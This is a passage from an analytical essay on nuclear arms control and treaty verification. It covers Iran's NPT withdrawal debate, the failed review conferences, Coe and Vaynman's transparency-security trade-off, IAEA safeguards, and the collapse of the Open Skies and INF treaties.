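In September an Iranian member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, filed an urgent proposal to leave the NPT. Supporters argued that staying would "bring nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). By November some of the calls to reconsider membership came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader (Press TV, *Iran’s NPT exit debate*, 2026). On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that members were ready to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided on one (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

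The leadership has held back. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the same committee, said in September that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal, according to the Egyptian news site Veto's *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). He argued that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating an exit could do the country further harm. A formal notice would give Iran's enemies three months' warning and a new argument for attacking. Staying does Iran little harm while it keeps inspectors out, and the threat to leave is still useful in negotiations.

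On 5 December 2026 Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not given notice of withdrawal. That day its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a forum in Qatar that talks could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if Washington was serious (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that he also hinted at a change in Iran's stated doctrine, which has been that it does not seek the bomb. Iran's security chief refuses to send the enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Euronews judged in November that the American midterm results had made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

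Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered an attack like the one on Iran, which makes the bomb look like protection. But Iran was in danger because it spent years close to a weapon without having one, and a government that had never started enriching would not have faced the same danger. The war therefore gives states a reason to stay well away from building a weapon, but it also gives any state already close to one a reason to finish it quickly.

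### Three failed conferences

The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed to agree at the last three reviews.

In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposal for a conference on the Middle East weapons-free zone promised in 1995. In 2022 Russia, which had invaded Ukraine six months earlier, objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

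The 2026 conference began with an American objection to Iran serving as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how it ended four weeks later. The American delegation insisted on keeping a sentence in the last draft that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so nobody formally blocked it. He said there were difficulties with other sections too.

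The record suggests that a third failure is less serious than Viet claimed when he called it "disastrous for this regime". A final document does not amend the treaty, and every obligation continues without one. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, five years after the second of those failures. Conferences that reached agreement have not achieved much either. The parties agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on a plan with 64 actions in 2010, and the nuclear powers left much of both undone.

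The failures do matter as a symptom, because the states responsible evidently thought that failure would do them little harm. In 2015 and 2022 a nuclear-weapon state gave up the document to protect its position in a regional dispute, and in 2026 the United States and Iran each preferred no document to the other's wording. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) describes the review process as "becoming irrelevant". That judgement is about the meetings, and the parties at this year's conference still stressed their general support for the treaty itself.

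### Durable or hollow?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. In more than five decades, only North Korea has left the NPT. South Africa gave up its own weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet ones on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states. Many governments angry about the slow pace of disarmament negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in 2017, but stayed in the NPT.

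The treaty accounts for only part of this. Many countries would never have wanted a bomb, and American alliances restrained some that might have. Still, the treaty made it much easier to tell a civilian programme from a military one, and gave other states legal grounds to object when a member crossed from one to the other.

The argument that the treaty is weakening rests mainly on Article VI. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting it. New START has expired without a replacement, China is expanding its arsenal, and France has announced that it will enlarge its own. The five are not negotiating on disarmament, and the United States has threatened to resume nuclear testing.

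This is advocacy, but the facts are not in much dispute. Over the longer term, however, the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. Most of that fall came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so we can infer little from it about the force of Article VI. The decline in usable weapons has also stopped.

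Many governments have been angry about broken disarmament promises for half a century, but none has left the treaty over them. This suggests that most non-nuclear states value the treaty chiefly because it restrains their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons. It still does so, though Iran's uncounted uranium makes that harder to confirm.

Doubts among American allies may be more dangerous, because these countries have the money and skill to build nuclear weapons and have refrained partly because the United States promised to defend them, a promise that is not in the NPT. For years, polls in South Korea have shown around 70 per cent support for a national bomb. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, publicly raised the possibility. Three months later he reaffirmed the country's NPT commitments in exchange for a larger say in American nuclear planning. In March 2025 the Polish prime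 minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Neither government has given notice of withdrawal from the treaty. If one did, its neighbours would have to reconsider their own restraint, and any that doubted the others would hold back could follow.

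## Inspection: what it must reveal and what it gives away

A government that doubts a rival's promise not to arm can ask to send inspectors. The rival may refuse even if it means to keep the promise, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see the permitted ones and how well soldiers guard them. Monitoring good enough to catch cheating may therefore also reveal what an enemy could exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this transparency-security trade-off the main obstacle to arms control.

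### How much checking a deal needs

Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches it and offers it concessions for not arming. They bargain over a prize worth 1 in every period. A deal without inspections holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight the states give to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
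- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse. The deal cannot offer a larger reward than this.
- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- W is what the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons.
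- V is what it gets if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward that the arming state risks by cheating. It loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the other state detects it.

With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 10, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.85. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least 0.66 ÷ 1.71, or about 0.39, which means the watching state can miss most attempts in any one period and still deter cheating.

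If arming is faster, so that the chance of success doubles to 0.2, the required τ rises to about 0.93. If instead the weapons bring half the advantage, so that W − V is 5, τ falls to about 0.11. This is why Coe and Vaynman think capping a technically skilled state at a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than holding it to zero, since a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that already faces a hundred.

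### What else the inspectors learn

If satellites and spies can't detect enough, the arming state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors usually learn more, so a deal must also meet a security requirement: the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

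In the example, a prize of 1 per period is worth 20 in total when δ is 0.95. Suppose W is 12, V is 2, and a collapse would lead to a conflict worth 16 to the inspecting state. That 16 and V add up to 18, so the conflict would destroy the other 2. The arming state could throw out the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth about 2.9 to it. A deal has to give it at least that much, which leaves at most 17.1 for the inspecting state.

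Now suppose what the inspectors learn raises the value of conflict to the inspecting state from 16 to 17. A deal is still possible if the inspectors detect cheating often enough. If the value rises to 18, the inspecting state would gain more by attacking than from any deal the other state would accept. The arming state can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits. Plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow, and civilian operators often run them. Turning the material into a bomb takes little space, and a state could do it at almost any military base, so checking for it would mean opening many bases to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out, for example, that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring the bases where Iran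 had reportedly tested high explosives.

How much inspection gives away also depends on the state, since an open society with a free press has fewer secrets for inspectors to stumble on. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman add that, without a deal, a state in their model shuts out observers only to protect its prospects in a conflict, since everyone already assumes it is arming.

### Iraq, battleships and satellites

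After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because of the places the inspectors wanted to enter. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

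Iraq is good evidence for the trade-off because it had no banned weapons left to hide. American officials took its refusals as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off there would have been a deal and no war in 2003. That conclusion is harder to accept because some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

The great powers limited battleships without inspections in the naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one through its ordinary sources. Armies and air forces were harder to limit this way, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly.

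Inspectors could have checked limits on land and air forces, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. Britain refused to accept inspectors at home, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France discovered this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

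In 1964, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear forces. That proposal failed, but the similar SALT I talks produced agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had improved enough by then for each country to count the other's missiles from space. The INF Treaty, by contrast, required inspectors, and the two countries agreed to it only after they had found less revealing ways to inspect.

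These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The theory explains why states sign agreements, but not how long the agreements last. Still, both requirements have to hold in every period, so a sound deal could fail later if cheating became quicker or inspection began to give more away.

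### When adversaries accept intrusive monitoring

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Some of these agreements have intrusive inspections, while others rely on little more than self-reporting. Vaynman argues that governments adopt intrusive inspections when political upheaval in a rival country, such as a new leader or mass protests, makes them less sure of what they know about it.

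When governments become less sure how each other will behave, the effect depends on whether they trusted each other before. Those that did had no need for a formal agreement, but if one becomes less predictable, the other puts the understanding in writing and adds some light reporting. Governments that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. If a change of leader lowers a government's estimate that its rival will cheat from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, a deal may become worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring. Argentina and Brazil seem to fit this second case, since their mutual nuclear inspections followed the end of military rule.

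The argument conflicts with the common advice to wait until a rival has proved trustworthy. If it is right, intrusive inspection is also often a sign of suspicion, which matters when comparing how long treaties last. Upheaval can presumably end agreements as well as start them.

### Who checks the seven treaties

| Treaty | How parties check | Who pays | Who judges compliance | Who decides what follows |
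|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Mutual inspection of any station; advance notice of expeditions | The inspecting state | Each party, which reports to the others | Consultative parties, by consensus |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Independent inspectorate (IAEA); self-reporting | IAEA members | IAEA board | IAEA board, then the UN Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Self-reporting; outside scientists measure the air | Parties, with aid for poorer ones | Implementation Committee | Meeting of all the parties |
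| ABM Treaty | National technical means; joint commission | Each side | Each side | Each side |
| INF Treaty | Mutual inspection until 2001; data exchange; national technical means; joint commission | The two sides | Each side | Each side |
| CFE Treaty | Mutual inspection; yearly data exchange; national technical means; joint commission | The parties | Each party | Each party, or the commission by consensus |
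| Open Skies | Mutual observation flights; joint commission | The parties, under cost-sharing rules | Each party | Each party, or the commission by consensus |

A joint commission is a standing meeting of the parties' diplomats and experts. It can clear up misunderstandings in private, but it has no inspectors of its own and cannot overrule a government. Of the seven treaties, only the NPT uses an independent inspectorate.

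### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Every non-nuclear state in the NPT must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the agency.

The system works much like a financial audit. The state declares all its nuclear material and reports every change. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should then hold 1,050. The operator takes stock, usually once a year, and the inspectors check the result by counting containers, weighing some of them, measuring their radiation and sending samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria. If they find 1,046 kilograms, they have to judge whether measurement error can explain the missing four. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the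 material.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The deadline for detection depends on how quickly the state could use the material in a bomb. The agency allows about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it inspects more often where λ is higher.

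This method works less well at large plants. If a factory separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not rule out a theft of that size, so the agency also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors who are present whenever the plant is running.

A more basic limit of accounting is that it covers only what the state has declared. In routine inspections, inspectors visit agreed points at declared sites. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has seldom done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre where the agency had regularly checked declared material in other buildings.

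### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States may accept or refuse it, and more than 140 have brought it into force. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on the fuel cycle and every building on its nuclear sites. This makes a secret programme harder to run, because the state has to hide the whole supply chain, not just the material.

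Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site, and other places the protocol covers, on 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They may wipe surfaces with cloth and have a laboratory test the cloth for uranium particles, which can show years later what people did in a room.

The protocol also allows "managed access". The host may cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors out of part of a building, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. Managed access is a practical way to reduce the trade-off, as is having an independent agency do the inspecting. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. But the state has to believe that the inspectors will keep its other secrets, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

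Governments, not inspectors, decide what happens to a violator. The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports to a board of 35 governments, which can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote and refer it to the Security Council. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw technical assistance.

Iran shows how an attack can upset such a system. It signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods, the second ending in 2021, but never ratified it. Since the bombing of its nuclear sites, an honest account of where its enriched uranium is would also tell attackers where to strike. Like Iraq, Iran would therefore have reason to keep inspectors away even if it had no plan to build a bomb, and a government that was building one would do the same.

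### How an Open Skies flight worked

The obligation in the Open Skies Treaty is inspection itself, through observation flights over members' territory. President Eisenhower first proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, and Moscow dismissed the idea as a plan for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating the following year.

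Each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. The active quota can't exceed the passive one, and the numbers must be equal between any two parties. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Other parties had 12 or fewer. A Federation of American Scientists list shows 12 for Turkey, six for Romania and two for Portugal.

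Under the Treaty on Open Skies, the visiting state gives 72 hours' notice, and the host can inspect the aircraft or insist on supplying its own. At least 24 hours before take-off, the visitors hand over a flight plan. It may cover any point in the country, including airspace the host has marked as hazardous. The host can propose changes for reasons such as weather, but not to hide a place. The host's monitors are on board during the flight, and the visit must normally end within 96 hours.

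The Open Skies Treaty limits what observation aircraft may record. Cameras may resolve detail no finer than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The limit is 50 centimetres for heat sensors and three metres for radar. Crews may not collect electronic signals or transmit images during the flight, and they must keep the sensors covered on the way into and out of the host country. The host gets a copy of everything the visitors record, and any other party to the treaty can obtain copies too.

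These rules greatly ease the trade-off. The host has three days to move or cover its most sensitive equipment, and it knows exactly what the visitors saw. But a state can't hide an army in three days, so the flights still reveal preparations for a large attack.

The parties had flown 1,580 missions by the time Russia left, according to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). Russia flew 646 of them and received 449.

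The Open Skies flights mattered most to countries without reconnaissance satellites. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that satellites often take pictures that are as good or better, but that they follow fixed orbits, can't photograph through cloud and are unavailable to most of the parties. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, stresses that allies in tense regions valued the chance to see for themselves. For the United States, which has the best satellites, the flights were mainly a service to its allies and a way to communicate with the Russian military.

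### Kaliningrad and Georgia

The Open Skies Treaty keeps observation aircraft at least ten kilometres from the border of any country that is not a party. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, and from 2010 it applied the ten-kilometre rule along their borders. Other parties regard both regions as part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, so they believed the rule did not apply. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian observation flights over its territory. In 2018 the dispute kept the parties from agreeing on flight quotas, and no regular flights took place that year.

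In 2014 Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. The United States retaliated in 2017 by restricting flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays at two air bases, and Russia then closed some of its airfields to American crews. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that in 2018 the United States temporarily blocked approval of Russia's new digital cameras, which needed every party's consent. In September 2019 Russia refused an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise, again citing safety.

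The restrictions hid rather little. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, calculated that a crew needed only slightly more than 500 kilometres to see all of Kaliningrad, and that cameras at the right height could photograph beyond the ten-kilometre strip. In February 2020 Russia allowed a 505-kilometre flight there. An American official replied that Russia still treated its obligations as something like guidelines, according to the Arms Control Association.

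That complaint was fair, because if each party can refuse flights it finds inconvenient, the right to see everything soon disappears. But the State Department had expressed concern in its published reports since 2005 and did not formally find a violation until 2018, and none of the other parties thought Russia's conduct was serious enough to endanger the treaty.

### Two exits

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020. Besides the violations, he alleged that Russia seemed to be using the images to choose targets for precision weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. The U.S. Department of Defense said more cautiously that Russia "may use it for military targeting". Targeting is the danger that the security requirement describes, but companies sold satellite images of similar quality, so ending the flights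 would have protected few American sites.

Declining American interest is a better explanation for the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. An article summarised by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, describes how several administrations lost enthusiasm for arms control, partly because they expected the United States to stay ahead without it. Trenin (2020) argued in *U.S. Withdrawal From Open Skies Bolsters Case for New Strategic Regime* that the Russian violations were a pretext and that the treaty had never been a major part of arms control. Ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the American concerns about Russia but publicly regretted the decision. The United States announced its withdrawal early enough for it to take effect whoever won the November 2020 election.

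The arrangement now put Russia at a disadvantage, because the United States could no longer fly over Russia but its allies could, and they might pass on what they saw. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia asked the other parties for written guarantees that they would not share data with Washington and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. On 22 December 2020 it demanded a binding answer by 1 January. Sixteen European parties rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking.

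Russia began its withdrawal in January 2021 and hinted that it might stop if the United States returned. As a candidate, President Biden had condemned the American exit, but rejoining seemed to require two-thirds of the Senate. In March the State Department told allies that rejoining while Russia was violating the treaty would send the "wrong message". On 27 May it told Russia that the United States would stay out. Russia gave formal notice three weeks later and left on 18 December.

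The trade-off explains part of this. The treaty was safe for Russia as long as the flights also exposed American territory. After the American exit, Russia would have revealed much the same information and learned less in return, which made leaving attractive even though the cameras had not changed.

The 32 remaining parties to the Open Skies Treaty have little territory left to observe. Russia's ministry estimated that the US and Russian withdrawals shrank the area under the treaty by about 80 per cent, and NATO members don't conduct observation flights over one another. Graef counted only eight parties that still had certified aircraft, and one of those parties had stopped flying. Belarus said in October 2025 that it would stay in the treaty, according to the state news agency BelTA.

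### Does stronger verification make treaties last?

Among the seven treaties, those with stronger inspections were not more likely to last. The INF and CFE treaties had some of the most intrusive inspections that rival powers have ever accepted, and neither still works. The Montreal Protocol has lasted with governments reporting their own compliance, and the Antarctic Treaty with occasional inspections by other parties. The NPT is the only survivor with strong inspections, and they apply only to the states without nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty relied mainly on satellites, but nothing the satellites missed led a party to withdraw.

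Inspection can be useful even if treaties that include it fail more often. Governments insist on it where they distrust each other most, and agreements between distrustful governments are more likely to fail anyway. Without inspections, the INF and CFE treaties might never have existed.

Who judges the evidence may matter more than how much inspectors collect. Under the NPT, the IAEA's board can find against a state that objects, and in 1995 the Montreal Protocol's parties adopted a decision on Russia's missed deadline over Russia's protest. Both treaties have lasted. Under the other five, no body can rule against a party without its consent, and only one of them, the Antarctic Treaty, has lasted. But the NPT and the Montreal Protocol have nearly universal membership, which may also explain why they lasted, and seven cases are too few to separate the two effects.

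A judge would not have been enough to save Open Skies either. Every party knew what Russia had restricted, including the exact limit, in kilometres, on flights over Kaliningrad. The United States treated the restrictions as grounds for leaving. Its European allies, who had fewer other ways of seeing into Russia, preferred to keep flying and argue about the restrictions in the treaty's commission.

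## When a violation is found and nothing follows: the INF Treaty

Unlike the Open Skies dispute, the dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about facts. The United States and Russia never agreed on the range of a Russian missile, and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

### What the treaty removed

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. European governments feared that the United States would hesitate to defend them with nuclear weapons if that meant risking its own cities. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries, starting in 1983, while also offering talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the missiles began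 to arrive. It came back in 1985, and two years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted President Reagan's 1981 proposal that neither side have any such missiles.

The ban covered ballistic missiles, which rockets throw into a high arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. It applied to both conventional and nuclear weapons, but only those launched from the ground, so ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of the same range. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692 by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

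Inspectors counted the missiles and watched their destruction. At first, they could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to sites listed in the treaty. Each side could keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile factory in the other's country. The American team watched the Votkinsk plant, which still made a permitted long-range missile that looked like the SS-20 from the outside.

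The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone, as the negotiators had planned. The ban had no end date, but after May 2001 each side had only national technical means to check it.

### The 9M729

In 2008 Russia began testing a new cruise missile at the Kapustin Yar test range. American intelligence noticed, but the tests did not look like violations. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from the ground, as long as it used a fixed launcher built only for testing.

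Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, later explained how Russia had used this exception. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a naval or air-launched weapon. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which looked like a test of a permitted short-range weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range. The missile was illegal despite the short flights, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the furthest it could fly before running out of fuel.

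Coats gave this account only in November 2018. The Obama administration had told Congress of its concerns in 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile. Some senators suspected the administration had kept quiet to protect New START's ratification. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said it had taken years to establish that the missile was ground-launched.

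Russia denied everything and complained that it had received no details. The United States replied that it had supplied the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. In November 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, which had not met since 2000. The meeting settled nothing, and Russia apparently began deploying the missile the following month. A second meeting in December 2017 also failed. By then the United States had publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia now admitted that the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range.

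In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service records that American officials refused because an inspection could not confirm how far the missile would fly. They demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway on 23 January, but NATO governments boycotted the event. The United States gave notice of withdrawal ten days later and left the treaty on 2 August.

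Later evidence counts against Russia's account. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, but if the figure is right, the missile violated the treaty.

### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of three violations, but two of the accusations were weak. It objected to the rockets that American missile defence crews used as practice targets, but these had never carried weapons, and the treaty permitted old booster rockets for research. It also argued that armed drones were cruise missiles, although a drone returns to base after firing.

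Russia's complaint about launchers was stronger. The United States had installed a missile defence site in Romania and was building another in Poland. Both used a land version of the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range well above 500 kilometres. The United States said that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. It also pointed out that the treaty banned only launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Tomahawk was a naval weapon. The Congressional Research Service found the Russian reading inconsistent with the treaty's definitions, but thought it might be hard to convince Russia that the two versions differed, since the treaty did not require externally visible differences.

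On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The US Army has since fielded the Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher based on the Mk-41, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025). These facts don't prove that the launchers in Romania could have fired Tomahawks, but Russia's complaint about them had some basis. That complaint can't explain the 9M729, however. Coats dated the missile's secret development to the mid-2000s, about ten years before the Romanian site opened.

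### No judge, and no penalty short of leaving

The treaty had no neutral body to establish the facts. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that legal responsibility lay exclusively with the United States and the Soviet Union, even though many of the missiles stood in other countries. European governments within reach of the 9M729 therefore had no formal part in judging whether it violated the treaty. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". The allies fully endorsed the American finding that December, more than four years after Washington had announced it.

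An independent panel could have worked out the missile's range from its weight, its fuel capacity and American tracking data. Russia would have had to let the panel inspect the missile, and the United States would have had to share secret intelligence. Either might have refused, but a Russian refusal would still have given the allies something to judge years earlier.

The parties also had no option between talking and leaving. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the usual punishment for cheating on an arms control treaty is to cheat in return or withdraw, which destroys the agreement it is meant to enforce. They recommend writing milder penalties into treaties, as the Montreal Protocol does with its non-compliance procedure. Their example is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed sanctions to return without anyone leaving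 the deal. Such penalties can also fail. When Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025, the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them and Iran did not go back to the deal's limits.

The United States had to improvise a response. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against companies that helped make the 9M729 and began research on a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as it did not test or build one. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. This resembled NATO's approach in 1979, but President Trump announced the withdrawal ten months later, before the research had produced anything the United States could trade. In the 1980s the Soviet Union agreed to give up the SS-20 only after American missiles were in Europe.

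Leaving the treaty freed the United States to develop ground-launched missiles, but it also freed Russia, which already had some, so it did not restore the balance. In 2017 James Mattis, then about to become defence secretary, had said that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". He was more worried that tolerating the violation could undermine other agreements, and withdrawing did nothing to repair that damage.

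American intelligence detected Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, but as in Coe and Vaynman's model, the threat of losing a deal deters only a government that values the deal.

### Did both sides want the missiles?

Russia had been looking for a way out of the treaty for years. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* traces the first sign to a March 2005 report that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart about a Russian withdrawal. In 2007 Ivanov told the next US defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted the missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year President Putin also threatened to leave the treaty over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

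Russia then proposed at the United Nations that the ban be opened to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the proposal, but no other country joined. China, India and Pakistan could benefit from American and Russian restraint without giving up their own missiles, and the INF Treaty had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to penalize countries that stayed out.

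Russia could have used the treaty's exit clause. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia stayed in to delay an American response while it finished the missile. This fits poorly with Helfer's argument that exit clauses encourage governments to leave openly instead of cheating. By cheating, Russia got the missile and left the United States to take much of the blame for ending the treaty.

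On the American side, the case rests mainly on China. In 2017 the US commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would be illegal if China were a party. John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser when Trump decided to leave, had argued in 2014 that the treaty restricted the United States in East Asia but not China. Trump cited both the Russian violation and China's absence from the treaty. Six months earlier, Rumer (2018) had written in *A Farewell to Arms . . . Control* that new technologies and shifts of power were making both sides doubt the old agreements.

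However, the Obama administration kept to the treaty for two and a half years after announcing Russia's violation, although China's missiles were already known. Trump's officials still called the treaty a pillar of international security in December 2017. Withdrawal would also have been much harder to defend to NATO if Russia had not violated the treaty.

Deployments since 2019 offer a rough test of motive. The United States sent the Typhon to the Philippines in April 2024 and has concentrated on Asia since. If it had left the treaty mainly because of the 9M729, it would probably have put its new missiles in Europe first. *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (Woody, 2026) describes the army's missile upgrades as largely a response to China's arsenal. Russia has used its new missiles against Ukraine and stationed some in Belarus, so concern about China seems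 a poor explanation for its motives, despite what Ivanov told Gates. The test is imperfect because the war in Ukraine changed Russia's needs after it had developed the 9M729.

The two explanations are largely compatible. Russia wanted missiles that the treaty banned and built them in secret. China's arsenal gave the United States a separate reason to leave the treaty, and Russia's violation gave it a justification that its allies would accept. A neutral panel might have proved the violation sooner, but it could not have given either government a reason to stay.

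### From moratorium to deployment

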